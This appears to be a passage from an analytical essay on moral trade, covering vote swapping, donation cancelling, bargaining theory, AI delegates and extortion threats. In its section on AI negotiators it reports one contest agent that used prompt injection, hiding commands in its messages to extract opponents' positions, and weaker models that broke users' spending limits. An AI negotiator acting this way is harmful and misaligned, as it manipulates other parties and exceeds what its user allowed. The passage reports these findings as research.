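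Coppock tested this on Trump Traders in 2016 with 4,500 third-party supporters in battleground states who had registered to swap. He randomly assigned 4,000 of them to the normal matching process. The site left the other 500 unmatched, so it seemed to them that no partner was available. After the election he asked everyone how they had voted. In the group that went through matching, 57 percent said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 25 percent in the unmatched group. The swaps appear to have changed about a third of the votes in the matching group, much more than he had predicted.

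The evidence is thin, though. Only 218 people answered the survey, and if the two groups replied at about the same rate, the 25 percent figure is based on roughly two dozen people. With Coppock's standard error of 8 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 48 points. People also reported their own votes, and those who had promised a partner to vote for Clinton had a reason to say they had done so, even in an anonymous survey.

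The reports of completed swaps are also puzzling. Only 37 percent of the matching group said they had swapped, but so did 15 percent of the people the site had left unmatched. Some of those may have found a partner elsewhere or misremembered. Coppock ignores this 15 percent and divides the 32-point effect by 37 percent to get an effect of 86.5 points per completed swap. Subtracting the 15 percent first gives an effect of more than 100 points, which is impossible. Either the small sample exaggerated the effect, or the reports of swaps are unreliable, or the matching process influenced people who never completed a swap. Swapping probably changed some votes, but it is unclear how many.

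Only 54 percent of Coppock's respondents thought that people on vote-swapping sites could be trusted to keep their promises. Many of the others had signed up anyway, presumably because a broken promise would do them little harm. Two powers deciding whether to give up weapons would have much more to lose. Coppock also suggests that swappers may feel a mild obligation to their partners, with whom they had chatted on Facebook before the election, but two foreign ministries might not feel the same.

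### Cancelling donations through Repledge

A tax law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a company called Repledge for the 2012 election. It planned to do for donors to the two main presidential candidates what the onlooker did for Rebecca and Christopher, but for thousands of people at once. Repledge would have collected the donors' money beforehand, so they would not have needed to trust a stranger.

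The FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015) describes the company's plan to run fund drives of one to two weeks. Each member would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. The payment processor would put a hold on the member's credit card, and when the drive ended the company would compare the totals. Suppose members had pledged $1,000 to candidate X and $700 to candidate Y. The company would send the matched $1,400 to the charities and the remaining $300 to X, and Y would get nothing. X would have $300 more than Y, just as if everyone had given directly.

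The company would divide the unmatched money in proportion to each pledge. If ten people pledged $100 each to X and twenty pledged $20 each to Y, the totals would be $1,000 and $400. Each supporter of X would then give $60 to X and $40 to charity, and all the money from Y's supporters would go to charity. Members would know the formula in advance and could check the published totals against it.

Members choose their own charities, so the two sides do not have to agree on one, unlike Rebecca and Christopher. But a donor might dislike the charity an opponent chooses. Repledge may have expected few such objections. Its request to the FEC (2015) mentioned education, medical research and help for veterans, which few people in either party oppose.

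The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, first considered the plan in 2012. Repledge needed four votes, but the commissioners split 3–3 on each draft opinion answering its request. The FEC's *Advisory opinion request 2012-08* (2012) records that they ended their consideration without issuing an opinion. The company asked again in 2015, and that November the commissioners approved the plan for the 2016 race. They reasoned that a pledge is only a conditional promise to contribute, and that Repledge would treat both candidates the same.

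The deadlock stopped Repledge in 2012 but did not end the project for good. Pelc reports that the platform never ran because it lacked money. Its founder estimated in 2012 that it would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to take credit card payments, though Pelc thinks it would cost far less today. That is very little compared with the $2.75 billion that he says the two parties raised in 2024. But Repledge planned to charge a fee of about 1 percent, so it would have needed some $200 million in pledges to recover the $2 million. Charities would have gained money and donors a clearer conscience, but neither campaign had any reason to pay for a service that sent its donations elsewhere.

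Donors would also have relied on existing institutions, including card companies, courts and a regulator that both parties accept. Two rival powers that wanted to cancel their military spending against each other's would first have to find someone they both trusted to hold the money.

### Paying for forests

Governments have made deals of this general kind. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia agreed to establish protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc calls this the prototype for more than 140 debt-for-nature swaps since. If Bolivia wanted only the financial relief, the trade was mixed, with a moral motive on only one side.

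Such deals may be less of a bargain than the discount makes them look. If a country's debt sells for 20 cents on the dollar, a charity can cancel $100 of it for $20, but the price is low because lenders doubt that the country will ever repay in full. A government that expected to repay only a fifth of the debt gains about $20 from the deal, and it may limit its conservation effort to match.

More than 140 swaps is good evidence that governments will sign them, but the number doesn't show how much forest the swaps have saved. Loggers can ignore a park that has no guards, and some forest is so remote that no one would have cleared it anyway. Another problem is that the charity does its part once, by canceling the debt, while the country is supposed to protect the land indefinitely. Later governments inherit the obligation after the benefit has gone, and may not share the views of the one that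 signed.

The Amazon Fund avoids some of this because Norway's payments to Brazil depend on performance. If clearing continues, Norway can stop paying, and if Brazil changes its mind, it loses future payments rather than money it has already spent. This seems a better model for groups whose leaders and priorities will change. It still needs a buyer who will keep paying and a seller who believes money can reasonably compensate for the forest.

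### What people say they would accept

Pelc ran two survey experiments in 2024 to find out whether ordinary Americans would accept a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. The first had 2,244 respondents, recruited to fill quotas for party, sex and age. He asked them to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause of their choice, and that someone called Taylor was about to give $100 to the opposite side. A friend suggests that they both give instead to a charity, which the respondent had already picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental group. Half the respondents considered a deal between a Democrat and a Republican, and the other half considered one between a supporter and an opponent of abortion rights.

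In the party version, 86.2 percent said they would agree, compared with 73 percent in the abortion version. Pelc also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that the deal would make the world better. People with strong views on their issue averaged 6.48, and people with weaker views averaged 7.16.

These results surprised Pelc, so he designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from November 1 to 4, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 respondents, all self-described Democrats or Republicans. He replaced the respondent's chosen charity with public park conservation, which he expected fewer people to feel strongly about. Even so, 83 percent accepted, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones.

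Pelc also varied the opponent, describing them to some respondents as a moderate and to others as strongly committed. This made almost no difference. He had predicted that people would gain more from stopping a committed opponent's donation, and he suggests that dislike of committed opponents cancelled out this attraction. A simpler explanation is that in his equations a kept deal is worth the same however strongly either side feels, since the opponent's $100 buys the same attack advertisement whether they are moderate or committed. The equations therefore imply no difference, unless respondents suspect that a committed opponent is more likely to cheat.

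In the first experiment, Pelc asked everyone, including those who had agreed, for the main reason they might think twice. The percentages below come from his counts, with 1,122 people in each version.

| Main reason to think twice | Party deal | Abortion deal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People should not make deals over political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
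| Organisations on my side use money more effectively | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust is the most common single worry in both versions, followed by discomfort with bargaining over beliefs. Pelc concludes that practical concerns outweigh moral ones, which is clearly true of the party deal. On abortion, however, the two moral objections together account for 29 percent of respondents, more than the 23 percent who mainly distrusted Taylor. Better enforcement would not satisfy people who think the bargain itself is wrong, and their share grows as the issue becomes more serious.

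The high acceptance rates probably overstate how much people want to trade. Respondents could take the deal, refuse it and fund their side, or say they were unsure. Pelc didn't ask whether they would rather have just given the $100 to the hospital. Anyone who preferred that would have accepted the deal, even though they didn't need Taylor's agreement to donate there. The money was also imaginary, and donors rarely make such deals with real money. It is also a little embarrassing to tell a researcher that you would rather pay for attack advertisements than for a children's hospital.

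Pelc's results only weakly support his introduction's claim that liberals and consequentialists are significantly more open to moral trade. Left-right ideology had no clear effect in the first experiment, and consequentialism had a weak effect in the first and none in the second. The evidence that religion matters is stronger. In the second experiment, atheists were more willing to trade, and among other respondents, those for whom religion mattered more were less willing.

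Pelc also tested whether a trade makes opponents think better of each other. In the second experiment, half of the respondents answered questions about political tolerance before they heard about the deal, and the other half answered after he told them that the other side had agreed to it. The second group was slightly more tolerant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pelc is more hopeful in the abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, which appears to be a later version of the work, and suggests that moral trade may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance. The experiment is weak evidence either way because it used a single imaginary deal with an imaginary opponent.

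If two movements put such a deal to a vote of their members, 73 percent support would be a landslide. The remaining 27 percent either rejected it or were unsure. They could stay out of trades between individuals, but a deal between whole movements would bind them too. They are also more likely to have strong views, and people with strong views do much of the donating and probably much of the organising. A leader might therefore win the vote easily but have to rely on members who opposed the deal to carry it out.

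### When an offer makes things worse

In his first experiment, Pelc gave half of his respondents a short text about vote trading in Congress before describing the deal. He expected the text to make moral trade seem normal, but those who read it were less willing to make the deal than those who read a neutral text about how a bill becomes law.

Pelc found a clear effect among respondents whose moral reasoning leaned towards duties and rules, but none among those who leaned towards consequences. He takes this as a sign that people who judge by principle found the comparison especially off-putting. His results do not quite establish that, because the effect could have been the same in both groups. The estimate was −0.214 for the first group and close to zero for the second, but the second group's 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.221 to 0.232, which includes the first group's estimate.

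Pelc links the backlash to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on taboo trade-offs, where people weigh a sacred value against an ordinary good such as money. In experiments they published in 2000, participants who faced a threat to a sacred value often reaffirmed it more strongly. On this account, the text about Congress may have reminded respondents that they were about to bargain with their principles, something the friendly story about Taylor had let them overlook.

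The same reaction could do much more damage in a violent conflict. In a 2007 study in *PNAS*, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki put hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinians. As in the pattern Tomasik describes, a material incentive hardened opposition to giving up something sacred, while a symbolic concession from the other side softened it. A negotiator who meets resistance would ordinarily offer a larger material incentive, which would make a settlement less likely with people who react this way.

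Pelc's high acceptance rates are compatible with this, because nobody in his surveys offered to buy anyone's beliefs. Each side made the same sacrifice, and the money went to a good cause. The abortion deal probably came closest to something sacred, and three times as many respondents said it would betray their beliefs. The debt-for-nature swaps offered governments financial relief for protecting land, and many agreed. A people who held the land sacred might have been insulted by an offer of any amount of money to give it up.

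The Israeli and Palestinian respondents were individuals answering questions about hypothetical deals, and opposing a deal less strongly is not the same as accepting it. Negotiators for a group may be more pragmatic than its members, but they have to defend the deal to those members. Opponents can easily call a payment a bribe. It is harder to say this of a concession that visibly hurt the other side, but that side's leaders must then justify it to people who also hold the conceded thing sacred.

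Some symbolic concessions require very little sacrifice. In 2024 some swing-state voters asked their vote-swap partners to write in "Arms embargo" or the name of Refaat Alareer, a Palestinian poet killed in the war, though those votes could not elect anyone. Laiken Jordahl, the Arizona activist, had planned to cast a protest vote but voted for Harris once he knew that someone else would cast the protest vote for him.

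## Who gets the surplus: bargaining power and AI negotiators

Two parties who could both gain from a deal still have to agree on which deal to make. In the earlier table of illustrative scores, the first party prefers option B and the second prefers C, although each party prefers either option to the default. Ord leaves this choice to bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people divide a gain they can get only by agreeing.

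### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. Let u1 and u2 be the scores that the two parties give an outcome, and d1 and d2 the scores they give the default, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the outcome that makes this product as large as possible:

(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

Each bracket is one party's surplus. The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so the rule never gives one side all the gains when the two could share them.

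Suppose two powers have incompatible plans for the same resources, and each values an outcome by the share it controls. The shares add up to 1 if nothing is wasted. Without a deal, the powers would use up 40 percent of the resources arming against each other, and each would end up with 0.3. A deal saves that 0.4. If they split it evenly, each gets 0.5, and the product of their surpluses is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. A final split of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a product of 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, so Nash's rule gives the even split.

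Now suppose that without a deal one power would get 0.6 and the other 0.1, perhaps because the first has a larger army. The deal saves 0.3, and the rule adds half of that to each default, so the powers get 0.75 and 0.25. The stronger power ends up with three times as much as the weaker one, even though they split the surplus evenly. It gets this without threatening anybody, though a power willing to make the other side's default worse could get even more.

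Nash started from four conditions he thought a reasonable settlement should meet. The outcome should be Pareto optimal. If the parties' positions are identical, they should gain equally. Changing the scale on which one party scores outcomes should not change the outcome chosen. And if the parties would choose an outcome from a long list, they should still choose it from a shorter list that includes it, provided the default stays the same. Nash proved that only the product rule meets all four conditions.

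The condition about scales is useful for moral trade because Ord's analysis has no common scale for two moral views. If one party multiplies all its scores by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the same outcome still wins. But the rule requires the parties to value a lottery at its expected score. In the earlier table, B and C each have a product of 3. A coin toss between them gives each party an expected score of 6 and has a product of 4, so Nash's rule selects the coin toss.

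Nash's second condition in effect assumes that both parties bargain equally well. Economists can relax it by raising one party's surplus to a higher power than the other's before multiplying them. With powers of 0.8 and 0.2, the more skilful party gets 80 percent of the total surplus. The table shows what happens when both skill and defaults vary.

| Defaults | First party's share of the surplus | Final result |
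|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 80% | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 50% | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 80% | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 20% | 0.66 and 0.34 |

With these numbers, defaults matter more than skill. A party with a strong default that bargains badly gets 0.66, more than the 0.62 a skilled party gets when the defaults are equal. Skill would matter more if the parties had more to lose from failing to agree. If a war would leave both with nothing, the total would all be surplus, and the skilled party would take 0.8 of it.

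### A rival rule

In 1975 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's condition about shorter lists. They thought the most a party could have gained should affect what it gets, even if nobody expected it to get that much. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, meaning the gain it would make if the other party got only its default.

The two rules agree on every even split in the table, because either party could hope for the entire surplus. They give different splits when one party is easier to satisfy. Suppose a war would leave both groups with nothing, and one group, the settlers, needs only a fifth of all resources to have everything it wants. The other group, the expanders, holds a linear view. Nash's rule gives the settlers their full fifth, so they score 1 and the expanders 0.8. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the settlers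 only a sixth, and each group scores about 0.83.

Moving from Nash's result to the other one reduces the settlers' gain by 17 percent and raises the expanders' gain by only 4 percent. Under Nash's rule, the change is not worth making because the proportional loss is larger than the proportional gain. Someone who thinks fairness means that both groups should get equally close to their ideals will want the change anyway. The choice between the rules is therefore a moral dispute, and the two groups are in conflict because they disagree about morality. Their interests also differ, since the settlers do better under Nash's rule and the expanders do better under the alternative.

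Both rules take the default as given. A group that believes its rival stole half of what the rival now holds will object to counting that half as part of the rival's starting point, and neither rule provides a way to resolve the objection.

The outcome also depends on when the groups bargain. Forethought points out that the distribution of power and what each side would get without an agreement can both change over time. Great wealth may also make people harder to satisfy. For these reasons, the same Nash rule could divide the cosmos quite differently in 2030 and in 2100. A group that expects to grow stronger therefore has a reason to delay the bargain, while its rival would want to settle early.

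### Unequal groups

Groups with different values will rarely have equal defaults. A rich group can wait longer for a deal, and a well-armed one expects to keep more if talks fail. Better AI can increase what a group can build or defend alone, and it can also give the group a better negotiator. A group with a default of 0.6 may therefore also take 80 percent of the surplus, which would leave its rival with 0.16.

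The rival would still be better off than with no deal, so the bargain can be voluntary and a Pareto improvement while preserving the existing inequality. Splitting the surplus evenly leaves the gap between the powers at 0.5, though the ratio improves from 6:1 to 3:1. If the stronger power takes 80 percent of the surplus, the gap grows to 0.68.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, is enthusiastic about private bargains but similarly concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute his land for very little because he needs cash now. If the factory had to buy the right to pollute, the farmer would be richer than if he had to pay for clean air. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from the rights that centuries of law have established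 and let democratic politics change them. Two rival powers have no shared legislature, so their starting points will mostly reflect what each can hold by force.

A defender of moral trade can grant all this and reply that the weaker party still does better than in a contest it would mostly lose. An even split gives it 0.25 instead of 0.1, an increase of 150 percent, while the stronger party's holdings grow by only 25 percent. Even if the weaker party gets just 0.16, it is 60 percent better off.

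A small group can do much better than this if it wants something that others value little. Forethought compares such a group to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and could improve it cheaply, a minority that cares a lot could pay them to do it. But once sellers learn how badly the multimillionaire wants the coins, they can ask for more, and the owner of the last missing coin can ask for a fortune.

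The reply seems right about the choice between trade and contest. A weak group that rejects a poor deal and fights will usually do worse, at least as it judges outcomes. But a deal can be better than fighting and still be unfair. The weaker group may also refuse for moral reasons. If it regards its rival's holdings as stolen, it may see signing the deal as approving the theft, and the evidence on sacred values suggests that a larger payment could make the offer more insulting.

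### Concentrated power and majority bans

Forethought identifies concentrated power as one of two obstacles that could spoil the results of trade even if contracts were easy to make and reliable. If only a few people have power, the correct moral view is less likely to have a supporter among them who can bargain for it.

A further problem for coexistence is that a dominant group gains so little from agreement that it may not bother to negotiate. If one group could get 0.98 of the cosmos on its own and everyone else would get nothing, a deal can save only 0.02. Nash's rule would give the dominant group 0.99 and leave 0.01 for the rest. That hundredth could still be enormous, and a group that is easy to satisfy might be content with it.

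The other obstacle, majority bans, can arise even when power is widely shared. Suppose 90 people dislike a practice but would each put up with it for $1, while 10 others would each pay $1,000 to keep it. The 10 could easily compensate the 90, but if everyone votes without making a deal, the practice loses by 90 to 10. Forethought adds that some people vote to show loyalty to their social group, so a ban could pass even if few of its supporters care much about the practice.

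Legislators reduce this problem by trading votes. Ord describes an independent senator, or the leader of a small single-issue party, who holds the balance of power and supports several of the government's major bills in return for the policy they care about most. This works only for a minority whose votes the government needs.

Minorities should not be able to buy exemptions from every ban. A majority that outlaws slavery, for example, has no duty to sell exemptions. So a society that wants to protect minority values has to decide which bans are open to bargaining, and its members will disagree about that as well. Rival powers would face the same problem if they made peace by forming a joint government. The smaller power would be wise to ask for a veto, or for territory where the joint majority has no say.

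### The case for AI delegates

Krier's essay builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict without a regulator. In practice they have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them, and each step is expensive. Krier expects personal AI agents to make all three much cheaper, and thinks work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. An agent acting for the parents of a child with asthma could set a high price for diesel trucks to enter their street, and a delivery company's agent would either pay it or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach a hospital, everyone's agents could drop the price to zero.

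Obadia (2026) makes a similar forecast in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funder, and imagines agents that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also predicts that agents will greatly reduce the costs of trading, but says the results for users will depend on how capable their agents are.

AI negotiators could help moral trade more than most kinds of exchange, because moral trade has hardly any markets. Victoria found Paul because they were already friends. An AI delegate that knew her views could search through millions of strangers for people who eat meat only for convenience and would like more money to go to the poor. It could also combine several small concessions into one deal, which human negotiators would find too tedious to bother with.

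A reader of Krier's essay replied that some of these costs are useful, because people show what they really want by making the effort to overcome them. AI has already made it easy to flood employers with customised job applications. Delegates could likewise flood a market for moral trade with offers from people who have no real interest in the cause, and honest traders would then need new ways to identify each other.

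Krier responds to concerns about inequality by arguing that cheap agents will help the weak organise. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price on the residents' behalf. Governments could provide basic agents for the poor, much as they provide public defenders. He also observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, which suggests that the best AI negotiators might become just as widely available.

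Any member of a coalition can hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes a club in which each homeowner privately states the lowest payment they would accept from a developer. The software then makes one offer for the group, and everyone receives the same price if the developer accepts. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because a higher figure doesn't increase that person's payment and may prevent the deal. This is true for most members, but if every homeowner has to consent, the common price must satisfy the most demanding one, who can raise it by asking for more. Two rival powers are always in this position, because every deal between them needs the consent of both.

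Krier's other remedies depend on a government. He would tax people on the price they claim, so that overstating it is expensive, and he accepts that the state must enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic acts. Citizens with different values could use such a system, but rival states would first have to create a substitute for the government.

### What happens when language models bargain

Several experiments have tested whether better negotiators win more when both sides use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The researchers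 ran each negotiation with five different buyer budgets and allowed up to 30 rounds of offers.

Stronger models generally got better terms. Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse weaker models did in unequal matches by using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 negotiations that all the pairings had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
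|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% |
| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% |

The weak sellers lost about 9.5 percent of the price on average, while the weak buyers paid up to about 2 percent extra. These figures understate the disadvantage, because the two sides were dividing only the margin between the wholesale cost and the retail price. Suppose an item retails for $100 and costs the seller $75. With the average discounts in the table, a DeepSeek-R1 seller facing a DeepSeek-R1 buyer keeps about $19 of the $25 margin, while a GPT-3.5 seller facing the same buyer keeps less than $8. A buyer represented by GPT-3.5 gets about half the discount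 that DeepSeek-R1 would have obtained.

Other results suggest how models lose. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then demanded that amount even when it was above the retail price. Weaker models also broke the user's spending limit more often. Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues think that a generous budget makes an agent settle too early. Part of the gap must be automatic, though, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy only at a discount unless it overspends.

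The toughest negotiators did not always earn the most. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but closed few deals, so it earned less in total than models that better balanced profit rate against the number of deals. For rival powers, a failed negotiation could be much worse than a lost sale, so sending a delegate that insists on 80 percent of the surplus may be dangerous.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation between unequal AI models, using real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each to spend in an office marketplace. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then agents negotiated for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, and in the other two each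 person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

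Anthropic did not tell the participants that their models differed, and it reports that those with the weaker model didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher.

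This is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The true proportion who prefer Opus could be from about 40 percent to nearly 80 percent. The participants were also colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and few people would investigate a loss of two dollars.

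Still, someone might miss even a large loss, because they can see the deal their delegate made but not the better one that another delegate would have made. Shoppers can compare prices, but if a movement's delegate agrees to give up a tenth of its territory for an end to factory farming, nobody can check a market price to learn that a twentieth would have been enough.

An AI negotiator's results may depend on its instructions as well as its model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and each faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. Some negotiations were only over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. Others were over a rental agreement or a job offer and covered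 several issues, so the agents could exchange a concession on one issue for a concession on another, as the vegetarian and the software advocate did.

The researchers had another model rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often and earned more points overall in the rental and job negotiations, but they got less than colder agents from the deals they made. Dominant agents got more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together. A group therefore has to choose how much of the joint gain to risk for a larger share.

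The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to manipulate the other model. It got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Their ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4 percent of the competition. The agent with the best combined results prepared carefully before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing its plans. It reached agreement 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 99th for value created. So a strong negotiator doesn't have to leave the other side with a poor deal, at least when there are several issues to trade.

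Anthropic, by contrast, found no significant benefit from instructions to negotiate aggressively once it accounted for the higher asking prices of the users who gave them. The two results are compatible, since Vaccaro and colleagues' contestants spent days testing their instructions to win prizes, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. A rich group could afford both the better model and specialists to instruct it.

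All three experiments tested ordinary trade in goods and contracts, usually with money as the measure of success, and the researchers could calculate who had gained. A delegate in a moral trade would first have to learn how much its side values animals compared with poverty relief, or forests compared with temples, and its side may never have decided. One agent in Anthropic's market bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A delegate that made a similar mistake about its group's moral priorities could bargain well and still give away what the group cared about most.

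If skill at bargaining over prices carries over to moral trade, rivals could remove one source of inequality by agreeing to use equally good delegates. In the example with defaults of 0.6 and 0.1, this would raise the weaker power's payoff from 0.16 to 0.25. The weaker power would still need a better default to reach 0.5, and its delegate could help with that only indirectly, for instance by finding other weak groups to ally with.

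## Threats and extortion

A party can improve its bargaining position by worsening what the other side gets if there is no deal. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he hands over the resources or the animals suffer, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

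Unlike a threat, an honest offer leaves Bob no worse off if he turns it down. Two groups that want the same galaxies would each be happier without the other, even if neither ever made a threat. So a better test for such rivals is whether Bob would prefer that Alice had been unable to make this particular proposal.

Alice's proposal is a value-destroying threat, a commitment to make the world worse according to another party's values unless that party concedes something. She could instead threaten to withhold something good. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes Forethought's essay, worries less about threats to withhold a benefit, because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by causing a specific harm, for the same loss to herself. But he notes that the law now protects much less against threats to withhold a benefit. They are also harder to distinguish from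 ordinary bargaining. If Victoria had told Paul that she would stop her existing $100 gift to the poor unless he gave up meat, some people would call it a threat and others a negotiation.

### How a threat changes the split

Nash's original solution takes the default as given. In his second version, published in 1953, each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the two then bargain with those commitments as the default.

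Suppose Alice and Bob, the two powers from the earlier example, each have a default of 0.3 and can share a total of 1 if they agree. Without threats, each gets 0.5. Now suppose Alice commits to an act that would leave her at 0.2 and Bob at −0.2 if they don't agree. Bob's score is negative because he considers that result worse than nothing. The defaults now add up to zero, so the surplus from agreeing is the full 1. Each party gets its default plus half the surplus, so Alice gets 0.7 and Bob gets 0.3.

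A threat like this benefits the side that makes it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Alice risks 0.1 of her own payoff to put 0.5 of Bob's at risk. This creates a gap of 0.4 between their default payoffs, and she gains half of it.

Bob's 0.3 is what he would have had with no deal and no threat, so he has lost his entire gain from trade to the threat. In Nash's model the parties know everything relevant and always settle, so nobody has to carry out a threat, but real talks can fail. If they fail one time in ten and Alice then carries out her threat, Bob's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.25.

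| Situation | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| No deal and no threat | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Deal without threats | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alice threatens, and they always settle | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Alice threatens, and talks fail one time in ten | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Both threaten, and talks fail one time in ten | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The last row assumes that Bob has an equally damaging threat, so that each of them would end up at −0.3 if they failed to agree. Their threats cancel out in the bargaining, so they still split the total evenly if they settle, but failing to agree is now worse for both.

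Most groups will be unevenly matched. The more a group cares about things that others can easily harm, the more those others can extract from it, so broad moral concern is a weakness when others make threats. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

### When executed threats outweigh the gains

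The damage from executed threats depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good ones. MacAskill considers a future in which such threats use up 1 percent of all resources. If bads and goods weigh the same, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value, one for the good those resources would have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the loss is 101 points, which makes the future worse than nothing.

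In unpublished work, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At a weight of 10, threats that used 1 percent of resources would lower a party's score by 11 points. That is a serious loss, but a good trade could still outweigh it. In the earlier table of resources, trade raised each party's score by as much as 0.4, or 40 points. To cancel a gain of that size, threats would have to use about 3.6 percent of resources at a weight of 10, but only about 0.4 percent at a weight of 100.

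These sums assume that value keeps rising with resources. On some views value has a ceiling, and then it matters whether the limit applies to the net total or to goods and bads separately. Suppose a vast civilisation devotes 99 percent of its resources to good things and 1 percent to carrying out threats. If the limit applies to the net total, the result is still enormously positive and reaches the ceiling. If goods have a ceiling of 100 and bads have a floor of −100, the 1 percent may be enough to reach the floor, which makes the total zero. Adding more good things can't raise it, because goods are already at their ceiling.

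Forethought asks, for each main type of moral view, whether trade would produce a mostly great future, meaning one at least half as good as the best feasible one. It assumes that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Prospect of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads count together, bads don't weigh very heavily | Likely |
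| Ceiling on value, goods and bads count together, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Ceiling on goods, separate floor on bads at least as far from zero | Unlikely, with a total of zero at most |
| Ceiling on goods, no floor on bads or a much lower one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and dependent on good hybrids |
| No ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

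If something reliably prevented value-destroying threats, only the linear views would still fall short, for lack of good hybrids. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. But it says that it has not studied the subject closely and that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

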